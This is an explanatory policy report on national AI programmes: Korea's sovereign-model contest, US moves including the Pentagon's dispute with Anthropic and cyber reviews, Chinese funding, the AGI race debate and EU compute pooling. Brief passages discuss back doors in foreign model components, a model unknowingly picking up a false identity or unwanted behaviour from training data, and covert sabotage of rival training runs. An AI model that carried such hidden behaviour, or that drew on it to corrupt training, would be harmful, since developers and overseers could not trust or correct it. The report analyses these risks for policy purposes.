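By this estimate, SK Telecom's A.X K1 used about a third as much training compute as Apertus. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, three times as many as Apertus and ten times as many as A.X K1. Training compute doesn't determine quality on its own, since better data and methods get more out of each calculation. But it is a useful check on claims that a country has joined the leaders because its model has hundreds of billions of parameters.

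SK Telecom bought the chips for A.X K1 itself, according to CNAS, although it also received government grants. A contest of this kind favours companies that can afford their own chips. It also pays several teams to learn the same lessons separately, which is wasteful if the only goal is one good model. The ministry could answer that a country with several experienced teams is less exposed if one fails.

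### What counts as "from scratch"?

In January 2026 the ministry cut two of the five teams. It dropped NC AI, from the games company NCSoft, because its score was too low, and Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company, on a question of principle.

Naver's model could process images and sound as well as text. It used an encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process, and Naver had taken the encoder's weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver replied that the encoder was a standard part and that it had trained the core language model itself. The ministry decided that a team had to train its own weights and that Naver's model wasn't independent enough.

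Another accusation, that Upstage had copied its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu, turned out to be wrong. The head of a rival start-up, Sionic AI, made the claim because some of the two models' weights looked nearly identical. Upstage showed its training records to experts. Weights of that type look similar in many unrelated models, and the accuser apologised.

The phrase "from scratch" is ambiguous because teams borrow to different degrees. Almost every team uses published designs and code, and nobody seriously objects, since a design contains nothing that a model has learned. A team can also add a trained foreign component, as Naver did, or continue training a complete foreign model, as ABEJA did. It can also start with random weights but train on text generated by other companies' models.

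Which of these a government should forbid depends on what it fears. If it fears losing access, Naver's encoder was harmless, because Naver already had the weights. If it fears hidden faults or back doors, the encoder is a problem, because nobody in Korea knows everything that went into it. If it wants engineers who can rebuild every part after a cut-off, it should at least ask Naver to show that it could train an encoder. The ministry's rule makes sense for the last two concerns. But it is blunt, because it removed one of the country's most experienced teams over a part that Naver could probably have replaced.

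Even a strict rule about weights doesn't guarantee independence. The Swiss consortium trained Apertus from scratch, yet Xu and colleagues found that version 1.5's answers sometimes name another company as its developer, especially in less common languages. They found nothing in the fine-tuning data that gave the model another company's identity. The most likely sources are web pages written by other chatbots, and the published reasoning of other models, which the consortium used in training. If a model can acquire a false identity this way, it could also acquire opinions or unwanted behaviour without its developers noticing.

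### The second round and a moving frontier

After the January cuts, the ministry gave an empty place to Motif Technologies, a start-up. The ministry scored the second round out of 100, with 40 points from benchmark tests, 35 from expert judges and 25 from users. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage.

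Motif objected to its elimination, and it had a reasonable case. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the four models' scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs the same tests on models from around the world.

| Team | Intelligence Index, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | Out |
| Upstage | 37 | Through |
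| SK Telecom | 35 | Through |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Through |

Motif had the best independent score but was eliminated, while the team with the worst score stayed in. Motif must have lost its lead on the 60 points that people awarded, so it asked the ministry for detailed scores and the criteria behind them. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days. In October there were still only three teams.

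There is a reasonable case for using judges. The government wants models that Korean companies and citizens will use, and a purely numerical contest would reward developers for training models to do well on tests, even if that didn't make the models more useful. But outsiders can't tell whether the judges valued usefulness or simply preferred famous companies. Publishing the judges' reasons would have helped, and would have taken the ministry very little effort.

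LG's next step suggests that the tests still mattered to the teams. On 9 November it offered free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its previous model. LG said the model's overall performance on 24 benchmarks had improved by more than 70 per cent in eight weeks, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). Its score on one office automation test rose from 16.9 to 74.6, but LG cut the number of supported languages from ten to two.

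These measurements, which are LG's own, put the model about level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model. In *LG AI's "K-EXAONE 2.0" has caught up with China's DeepSeek*, Lee Seung-woo qualifies the claim in his headline. He notes that Flash is DeepSeek's lighter model, that China's GLM-5.3 beat LG's on three of the four tests of independent work, and that LG published no results in Korean. A jump that large in eight weeks may be real progress, or LG may have trained the model for the kinds of task on which it had done badly. An independent test of version 2.5 would help to settle the question.

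None of the August scores appears to reach 95 per cent of the frontier. Motif's 47 would meet that target only if the best model in the world scored below 50, and LG's 31 only if it scored below 33. The ministry now doubts the target. A vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that models had improved much faster since April, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and that the gap had widened, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. He defended the contest by saying that few Korean companies had been trying to build their own models a year earlier. He also said it had helped a Korean model reach third place in the world on Artificial Analysis' rankings, although the highest-scoring Korean model in August came from Motif, which the ministry had just eliminated.

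A target set as a percentage of frontier models' performance is hard to plan for in a contest that lasts more than a year. Teams have to plan their chips and data months ahead, but the score they need depends on what American and Chinese companies release in the meantime. A fixed target would make planning easier, but a team could meet it with a model that was ordinary by the time of the award.

In September the government considered dropping the final evaluation, but it has since decided to finish the contest and run a separate programme for frontier models alongside it. The ministry is due to choose two finalists in February 2027, and the new programme should start in March (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The finalists will be invited to join first. The government has asked the National Assembly for 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5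 billion), of which 3.85 trillion won is for more chips. Critics want to know how the new programme differs from the contest, which was also supposed to produce a model close to the frontier.

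## 2023 to 2026: the United States and China, where the frontier firms are at home

South Korea is using public money to help its companies try to build a frontier model. The United States and China already have companies that build such models, so their governments instead have to work out how to get what they want from firms they don't own. They can buy from these firms, supply what they lack, give them orders or restrict them. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the American government hired Anthropic, declared it a risk to military supply chains, and ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models.

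In October 2024, President Joe Biden wrote in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) that American security agencies had pioneered radar and satellite navigation, but that the shift to large AI models had happened mostly outside government. Private companies now had much of the computing power and expertise.

### What Washington supplies

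American academics, like Nigel Shadbolt's colleagues in Britain, lacked a dependable supply of compute. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to provide it, costing $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, opened a pilot that relied heavily on computing time and credits from other agencies and companies. In NSM-25, Biden told the foundation to use the pilot and any successor to support universities, non-profits and independent researchers who would otherwise lack computing power. The NAIRR lets more people study AI, but it was not intended to produce a public rival to GPT-4. Even the full proposal averaged only about $430 million a year, shared among researchers in every field.

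In the memorandum, Biden also told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists and permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines, and to look for weak points in the supply chain that a foreign power could attack. He warned that competitors might soon devote resources to AI that American developers could not match without supportive policies. Faster visas and permits were probably the most useful help in the memorandum, because they cost the Treasury little and companies cannot issue their own.

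Stargate is a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI, though people often mistake it for a government programme because President Donald Trump announced it at the White House, on 21 January 2025. Its first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm and the only one of the four with state backing. They said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years. Trump offered to help them get electricity, but the federal government put in no money.

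The Genesis Mission is the closest American equivalent to other countries' capability programmes. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), in which he compared it to the Manhattan Project. He told the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories into one platform. Researchers would use it to train foundation models for particular sciences and build AI agents that test hypotheses.

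A laboratory that needs a new alloy for a fusion reactor, for example, could use a model trained on decades of federal measurements to propose thousands of candidates. A simulation could discard most of them, and a robotic laboratory could make and test the rest. The results would then be added to the model's training data. Trump did not ask for a general-purpose model that competes with OpenAI's, and none of this work requires one.

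The order gave the energy secretary 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show a first version of the platform working on at least one scientific problem. It specifies no budget, and everything in it depends on money that Congress has yet to approve. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at 1940s prices and built whole towns and factories. Genesis mainly connects existing facilities, so the two are comparable in the urgency Trump wanted to convey but hardly in scale.

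### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for AI agents that would help with military and administrative work. The maximum total, $800 million, is less than 0.2 per cent of what Stargate's investors hoped to spend, so the Pentagon can't expect to set terms through its spending alone.

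Anthropic had gone further than its competitors in working with the military. According to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had been the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. He said its model, Claude, had uses including intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations.

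When the two sides renegotiated the contract, the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", while Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then ordered military contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic and gave it six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

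The Pentagon said on 5 March 2026 that it had formally notified Anthropic that the company was designated a supply-chain risk (Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). No American company had received this designation before. The government had reserved it for firms from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei (Hürriyet Daily News, *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*, 2026).

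The formal measure was narrower than Hegseth's post. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that Amodei said the measure covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On his reading, an aircraft manufacturer could still use Claude for its airliners but not for its fighters. An unnamed source told ARY News that the military was using Anthropic's technology in operations in Iran at the time.

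The Pentagon made a serious argument that elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a commander can't plan around a tool whose supplier may object halfway through an operation. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to limit particular military actions, and it offered to keep its models available during a handover. It could also argue that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is old. For example, an agency can legally buy location records companies have collected on millions of people, and a capable model could turn those records into a file on each person.

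Even if the Pentagon was right about the terms, it could have taken the ordinary step of letting this contract lapse, since it had contracts with three other developers. The statute it used is meant to keep adversaries from sabotaging military equipment, so it was an odd choice against a supplier that states its limits openly. A start-up with scruples of its own might reasonably respond by not bidding for contracts. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large American technology companies, warned that using such powers in a purchasing dispute could make it harder for the government to get the best tools, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* (2026).

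Anthropic went to court on 9 March. In June, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25. Security agencies must now ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. They must also buy models from several vendors faster.

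In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House blames NSM-25 for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". A simpler explanation is that one vendor reached the classified networks first. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump promised to respect civil liberties but gave agencies little guidance on how to do so.

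An agency can require the developer to install a model's weights on government machines so that the vendor can't switch it off, but it still needs the developer for the next version. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a polemical preprint, argues that open-weight models solve this problem because no vendor can withdraw them. He also claims that these models have caught up with the frontier. In the British and American tests of July 2026, however, China's Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models, which contradicts his claim at least for cyber-attacks. Grogan notes that most of the leading open reasoning models are Chinese, which is another difficulty for the Pentagon.

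The Pentagon has the same worry about its supplier that leads other governments to build national models. But the Pentagon can punish an American supplier under American law, while a Swiss or Korean ministry with the same complaint could only look for another supplier or go without.

### Review before release

The Trump administration also wanted to see powerful models before criminals and foreign spies could use them. A draft order would have given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release. Trump dropped plans to sign it in May 2026 because he worried it would make American companies lose their lead over China, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to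 30 days.

Under the order, officials develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer can choose with officials. CAISI, the American testing centre, makes none of these decisions because it is part of the Commerce Department, which only advises.

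The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The partners would include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix security holes in their systems before its public release. Trump also told the homeland security department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order therefore serves as a capability programme as well as a safeguard, because it gives small hospitals a route to a frontier model.

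The cyber reviews depend on developers choosing to take part, and Trump explicitly said the order does not authorise a licensing system. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the policy but wanted Congress to make it mandatory. The administration did have other compulsory powers, and ten days later it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two models.

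### A committee called the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 Trump suggested an "AI Force" comparable to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'*). On 4 October he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee that coordinates federal work on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

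The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Britain's 2023 taskforce similarly reported to the prime minister, but it also had £100 million and soon had its own researchers. Clayton's group has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, and it will not run a laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). The group brings together the officials who buy, regulate and spy on AI, which may matter more than its budget. In a memorandum of 13 October, which it made public in November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to deal with Clayton's group and coordinate prosecutions, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

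On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The Pentagon office that had signed the 2025 contracts took its new name from that order, becoming the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Its head promised to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Marine Corps told its staff that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The meaning of "sovereign" is as unclear here as elsewhere, since the July 2025 contracts were for models that private companies own.

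### China: funds, computing plans and laboratories

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The central government has since used the same four kinds of power as Washington, but it offers more direct financial support and more often makes its restraints compulsory. Cities and provinces do much of the spending and compete for AI companies.

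The Chinese government plans computing capacity much as it plans railways. In 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs under the "East Data, West Computing" programme, which moves data processing from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheaper land and power. In October 2023 six government departments set a target of more than 300 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) of national capacity by 2025, including about 35 per cent for "intelligent computing", the kind that suits AI.

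A total like this is a poor measure of what China can train. It includes older machines and machines spread across many sites, and a developer can't easily combine small clusters in different provinces for one training run. Some of the capacity also stood idle. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused, partly because local governments and inexperienced investors had built data centres that AI developers didn't want. Those reports were not a national survey, but they are a good reason not to count every completed data centre as usable capacity.

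The state's investment funds are just as easy to overcount.

| Fund | Announced size | Problem with counting it as AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund (May 2024) | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion | Serves the whole semiconductor industry |
| National AI industry fund (January 2025) | 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion | The chip fund is one of its investors, so some money would count twice |
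| National venture capital guidance fund (March 2025) | Nearly 1 trillion yuan, about $138 billion | A target over 20 years, including local and private money, for several technologies |

These add up to almost $200 billion, but that total does not correspond to any actual budget. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, traces individual investments by Chinese government venture funds. The funds invested across more of the country than private investors did, and in companies that looked weaker at first. Those companies nonetheless grew faster afterwards, and private investors often followed the state's lead. This is better evidence than a headline total, but it covers AI companies of all kinds, few of which build frontier models.

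The Chinese state also pays for laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, train models, publish data and tools, and employ researchers who often move on to companies. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, grew out of Tsinghua, a state university, and later took money from several city governments. Some cities also give smaller developers vouchers that cover part of their computing bills, much like India's subsidy.

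State support explains only part of China's success. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the Qwen models come from the internet company Alibaba. Grogan rightly treats these model families as parallel efforts. The government helped to educate the engineers and build the power supply, but there is no good evidence that it commissioned either family.

Chinese law lets regulators hold developers back. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Unlike Trump's cyber review, these legal requirements largely concern political content. The government's industrial aims can also conflict. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips to build up domestic suppliers, even though model developers were short of good chips.

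In August 2025 China's State Council set out a programme called "AI Plus", with a target of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The council wanted AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices. These targets have little to do with being first to build a machine that matches human beings, which matters for the American debate about a race to build one.

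### The argument for a race

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, it defined AGI as systems that equal or surpass human abilities across all cognitive domains. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give top priority to orders for AI equipment. The project would therefore have made large-scale use of private firms, whereas the army directed the work and owned the factories in the original Manhattan Project.

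The case for such a programme has four premises:

1. AGI would give the country that has it a decisive advantage.
2. China will get there if the United States doesn't get there first.
3. A government programme would bring the United States there sooner.
4. The world is safer if the United States is first.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the claim of decisive advantage, telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Automated research strengthens the claim. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace. But weapons still need factories and tests, and the rival may already have a deterrent. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world from 1945 to 1949, yet could not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe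 or building its own bomb. Helberg's statement that early movers can often shift the balance of power is about right, but it doesn't establish that their advantage would be decisive.

The commission offered little evidence that China was close to AGI or trying to get there first. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, called the evidence "threadbare". The commission's description of the two countries as "neck and neck" referred to critical technologies in general, with the leader varying from one to another, as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports. There is more evidence of Chinese ability now, since Chinese companies release strong models soon after the American leaders do. That supports the view that China would follow an American breakthrough, but it doesn't show that it would make one first.

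The original Manhattan Project is a warning that a large programme can easily outlast the belief that justified it. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up a full-scale effort in 1942. By late 1944 Allied investigators had captured documents showing how little the Germans had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the project's purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed.

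It is also unclear how much a government programme would speed up American developers. Several companies are already spending huge sums to build AGI, whereas no company would have built an atomic bomb in 1942, so public money would partly replace private money. The state can still help with things that companies can't buy, such as visas, permits and protection from spies, but it can do that without a crash programme. Secrecy and security clearances might even slow the work, because a large share of American AI researchers were born abroad. Faster American progress also doesn't translate fully into a lead, because rivals can learn from it. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project saved their country a good deal of time, and AI companies publish some of their methods.

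### Is it safer to be first?

A simple model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman shows why a lead could make AI safer and why a race could remove that benefit. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

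Suppose the American team has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5, and the rival takes no precautions. The Americans can still win with a safety level just below 0.3, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If a government programme raises their capability to 1.0, they can win with a safety level of almost 0.5, and the risk falls to about 50 per cent. But if the rival makes an equal gain, from 0.5 to 0.7, the gap returns to 0.3 and the risk to about 70 per cent, so both countries have paid for faster progress without making it safer.

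The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. Supporters of a race expect the leader to widen its lead and use some of it to take precautions. Critics expect the rival to respond, and doubt that the leader would slow down. The history of Trump's review order supports the critics. Although no Chinese breakthrough had forced him to, he put off a voluntary 90-day review and then accepted only 30 days because he feared losing ground to China.

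Supporters can reply that officials may find most of what they need in 30 days, and that a long delay could let developers with weaker safeguards take the lead. NIST's finding that Chinese models were easier to hijack gives them some support. But their reply justifies a short review only as long as the leader still conducts one, and the same fear of China can justify cutting the review from 30 days to ten.

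"Safer" also depends on who is judging. The commission assumed that an American victory would be safe for everyone, but a Chinese official could make the same case to Beijing for a Chinese victory. Even Americans have reason to ask what their government would do with AGI, since one of the limits that Anthropic defended in its dispute with the Pentagon was on domestic mass surveillance.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, raise a different objection to the plan. They argue that China would spy on a programme that promised permanent American dominance, and would interfere if it believed the project was close to success. It might start by secretly corrupting a training run, go on to cyber-attacks on power or cooling systems, and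 as a last resort bomb the data centres. The United States would have the same reasons to attack a Chinese project.

The three authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace if both sides understood it. They want governments to make the threat explicit and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also favour keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and support government help for American chip-making. They object to bids for a monopoly, and most capability programmes fall well short of that.

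Critics often reply that the threat isn't credible. Nuclear missiles are visible from space and one explosion proves that a bomb works, but a training run for a dangerous system may look much like one for the next commercial chatbot. China might therefore act too late, or attack a harmless project. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would also risk nuclear war, which ought to deter China. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more than before.

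These replies weaken the idea that sabotage would reliably prevent a monopoly, but they don't make a race look safe. A rival that can't tell whether a project is building a chatbot or seeking dominance may attack by mistake, and covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war. It is harder for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to explain why China would wait for a government project when OpenAI's data centres could produce the same system. The best answer is that a company's plans leave China unsure what the US government intends, whereas a president who announces a national race to AGI, with the Pentagon placing the orders, removes most of that doubt.

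## 2024 to 2026: Europe's plans for shared computing and a shared model

No European government can match the sums that American and Chinese developers spend on frontier models. Since 2024 the European Union (EU) has tried to pool its members' computers, money and researchers. By early December 2026 it had 19 public computing centres for AI, a winner in a model competition, and a research laboratory that was still mostly a plan. It had not chosen a site for any of the very large data centres it announced in February 2025.

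### What pooling buys

Once someone has paid to train a model, another copy of its weights costs almost nothing. If 27 countries each train a similar general model, they pay 27 times for something they could have bought once. Sharing doesn't save money in the same way when running the model, because every extra user needs more chip time whoever owns it. The case for pooling is therefore stronger for training a model than for running it in hospitals and ministries.

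Rising costs limit how long the advantage lasts. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of frontier models at two to three and a half times a year. Suppose a group of states can spend n times as much as one member could alone, and the cost multiplies by g each year. Pooling then lets that member keep up for longer by

extra years = ln n ÷ ln g

Germany has nearly a quarter of the EU's economy. If every member paid in proportion to its economy, n would be about four for Germany, and joining would give it one to two extra years at the frontier. Finland, with roughly a sixtieth of the EU's economy, would gain three to six years. The states whose money the project needs most would therefore gain the least time. The formula leaves out other benefits, such as the better price a large buyer can negotiate for chips. Chatham House expects middle powers to struggle to meet their infrastructure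 needs without sharing resources.

### A CERN for AI

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. It is the usual example of countries pooling resources successfully, and people have used its name for very different AI plans.

Writing in the New York Times in 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN-like international project to teach machines to read. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Frontier AI initiative*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is about a public-private laboratory that France, Germany and the European Commission had just announced.

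| | Marcus | MAGIC | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic advances, starting with reading | Safe development of AGI, without a race | More reliable frontier models and less dependence on foreign ones |
| Members | International | Signatory states, which would ban such work elsewhere | EU states, with partners such as Canada, Switzerland and Britain |
| Secrecy | Open | Very tight security | Protection for sensitive research |
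| Who gets the results | Everyone, as a public good | The signatories share the benefits | Private investors take over promising work once they can pay for it |

Marcus wanted to stop a few companies from owning the technology, whereas MAGIC would deliberately create a monopoly. MAGIC would also require the United States and China to shut down their companies' frontier research, which neither has offered to do. CFG's plan is more practical, but if a public laboratory does the risky early research and private investors take over the successes, taxpayers pay for all the failures. A government that agrees to this should ask for shares or free licences in return.

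The comparison with a physics laboratory fails when it comes to sharing the results. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its findings and rules out work for military purposes. The members could accept this because discoveries such as the Higgs boson have no direct commercial or military use. A frontier model has paying customers from the day of its release, and it can help find security holes in an enemy's computers. If a shared laboratory published the model's weights, its members' companies would gain no advantage over American and Chinese rivals, and attackers could use the model too. If it kept the weights secret, the members would have to agree who may use them and for what, and what happens when a member leaves.

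CERN's experience with the World Wide Web is a warning about this. Its researchers invented the web, and in 1993 CERN gave the software away. The whole world benefited, but American companies made most of the money.

Physics equipment also lasts longer. CERN's main collider started up in 2008 and is still the most powerful in the world, whereas a cluster of AI chips falls behind within a few years. Governments would have to renegotiate a large bill each time they replaced the chips. CFG uses the comparison only to show that teams of many nationalities can work well together. It warns against making decisions by consensus and offers Matt Clifford's early leadership of Britain's AI Safety Institute as a partial model.

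The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also took up the phrase. In October 2025 Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* that the EU's new strategy for AI in science reflected von der Leyen's "CERN of AI" approach. The strategy led to a scheme called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral among those that have pledged contributions, which can be models, computing time, software licences or training. RAISE mostly distributes other organisations' tools, so it has more in common with the American research resource, NAIRR, than with CERN, though a biologist may find it very useful.

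### €200 billion, and how much of it is firm

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. A group of companies and investors said they intended to put in about €150 billion of that over five years, and the EU was to add the other €50 billion. The total does not come from a single budget, and the separate programmes are easier to check.

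| Programme | Public money | Private money sought | Sites | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | About €10 billion, EU and national | Not the main source | 19 | Some running, others still buying machines |
| Gigafactories | About €1 billion firm from the EU, for states to match | At least €20 billion | Up to seven, none chosen | Bidding open |
| OpenEuroLLM | About €20 million from the EU, in a budget of €37 million | None announced | 20 organisations | Three-year project, begun in February 2025 |
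| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Computing time only | None announced | Existing EU supercomputers | Winner chosen in June |
| European Future AI Initiative | Computing time, under study | About €800 million, partly in kind | None named | Launched 2 December |

An AI factory is a public supercomputer centre with staff who help companies and researchers train models. The EU and its members buy the machines together through a body called EuroHPC. The first seven centres won approval in December 2024, and the most powerful now has 25,000 advanced processors. In 2026, EuroHPC was still advertising for a supplier for the Dutch centre, in a tender titled *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of NLAIF Supercomputer*.

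Gigafactories are supposed to be several times larger, and private companies will own them. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited consortia to bid for up to four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 processors each and up to three large ones with at least 100,000. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* gives the EU's maximum contribution to each project, from which the whole offer follows:

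first phase: 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

second phase: 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

Member states match these sums, which brings the public total to the advertised €10 billion. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), only the first €1 billion of EU money is secured, and the rest depends on a long-term budget that member states have yet to agree. If they match that billion in full, the secured public money comes to €2 billion, one-fifteenth of the €30 billion in the headlines. A large site can open with 40,000 processors and doesn't need to reach 100,000 until the second phase, which has no secured funding.

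The public money buys computing time and doesn't pay for construction directly. France, for example, promised to order €100 million worth for its administration, hospitals and researchers if a site in France wins. Having a guaranteed first customer should help the owners borrow, while private investors bear most of the loss if there are no others. The design is sensible after China's experience with idle data centres. But it also means the plan fails if companies don't expect enough other customers, and TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom, which is considering a bid, is wary of the economics.

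An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had received no bids in the formal call and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids is a weak sign of low interest, because bidders for large contracts rarely submit three weeks early. Several groups have said they will compete. Telefónica and Santander are in a consortium with the Spanish and Catalan governments. Orange belongs to another, and the Swedish operator Telia has joined Nokia to propose linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

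The winners must start operating their sites within 18 months of signing their contracts. If they sign in mid-2027, the first sites could open around the end of 2028.

### A model in 24 languages

The EU has tried several times to get a shared model built. In June 2024 the Commission chose four small companies to train models on EuroHPC's machines. OpenEuroLLM followed in February 2025, led by Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague. It brings together 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build open models in all the EU's official languages. Its €37 million budget mainly pays for staff and doesn't include computing time. In 2025 it published small reference models for individual languages as a first step. Critics doubted that 20 organisations could work with the focus of one company. The arrangement is better suited to collecting Maltese or Latvian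 text than to making the hundreds of quick decisions in a large training run.

A single company, Italy's Domyn, leads the third attempt. In February 2026 the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters. On 19 June it chose Domyn's consortium, EUROPA (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model will be open, cover 24 languages, and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

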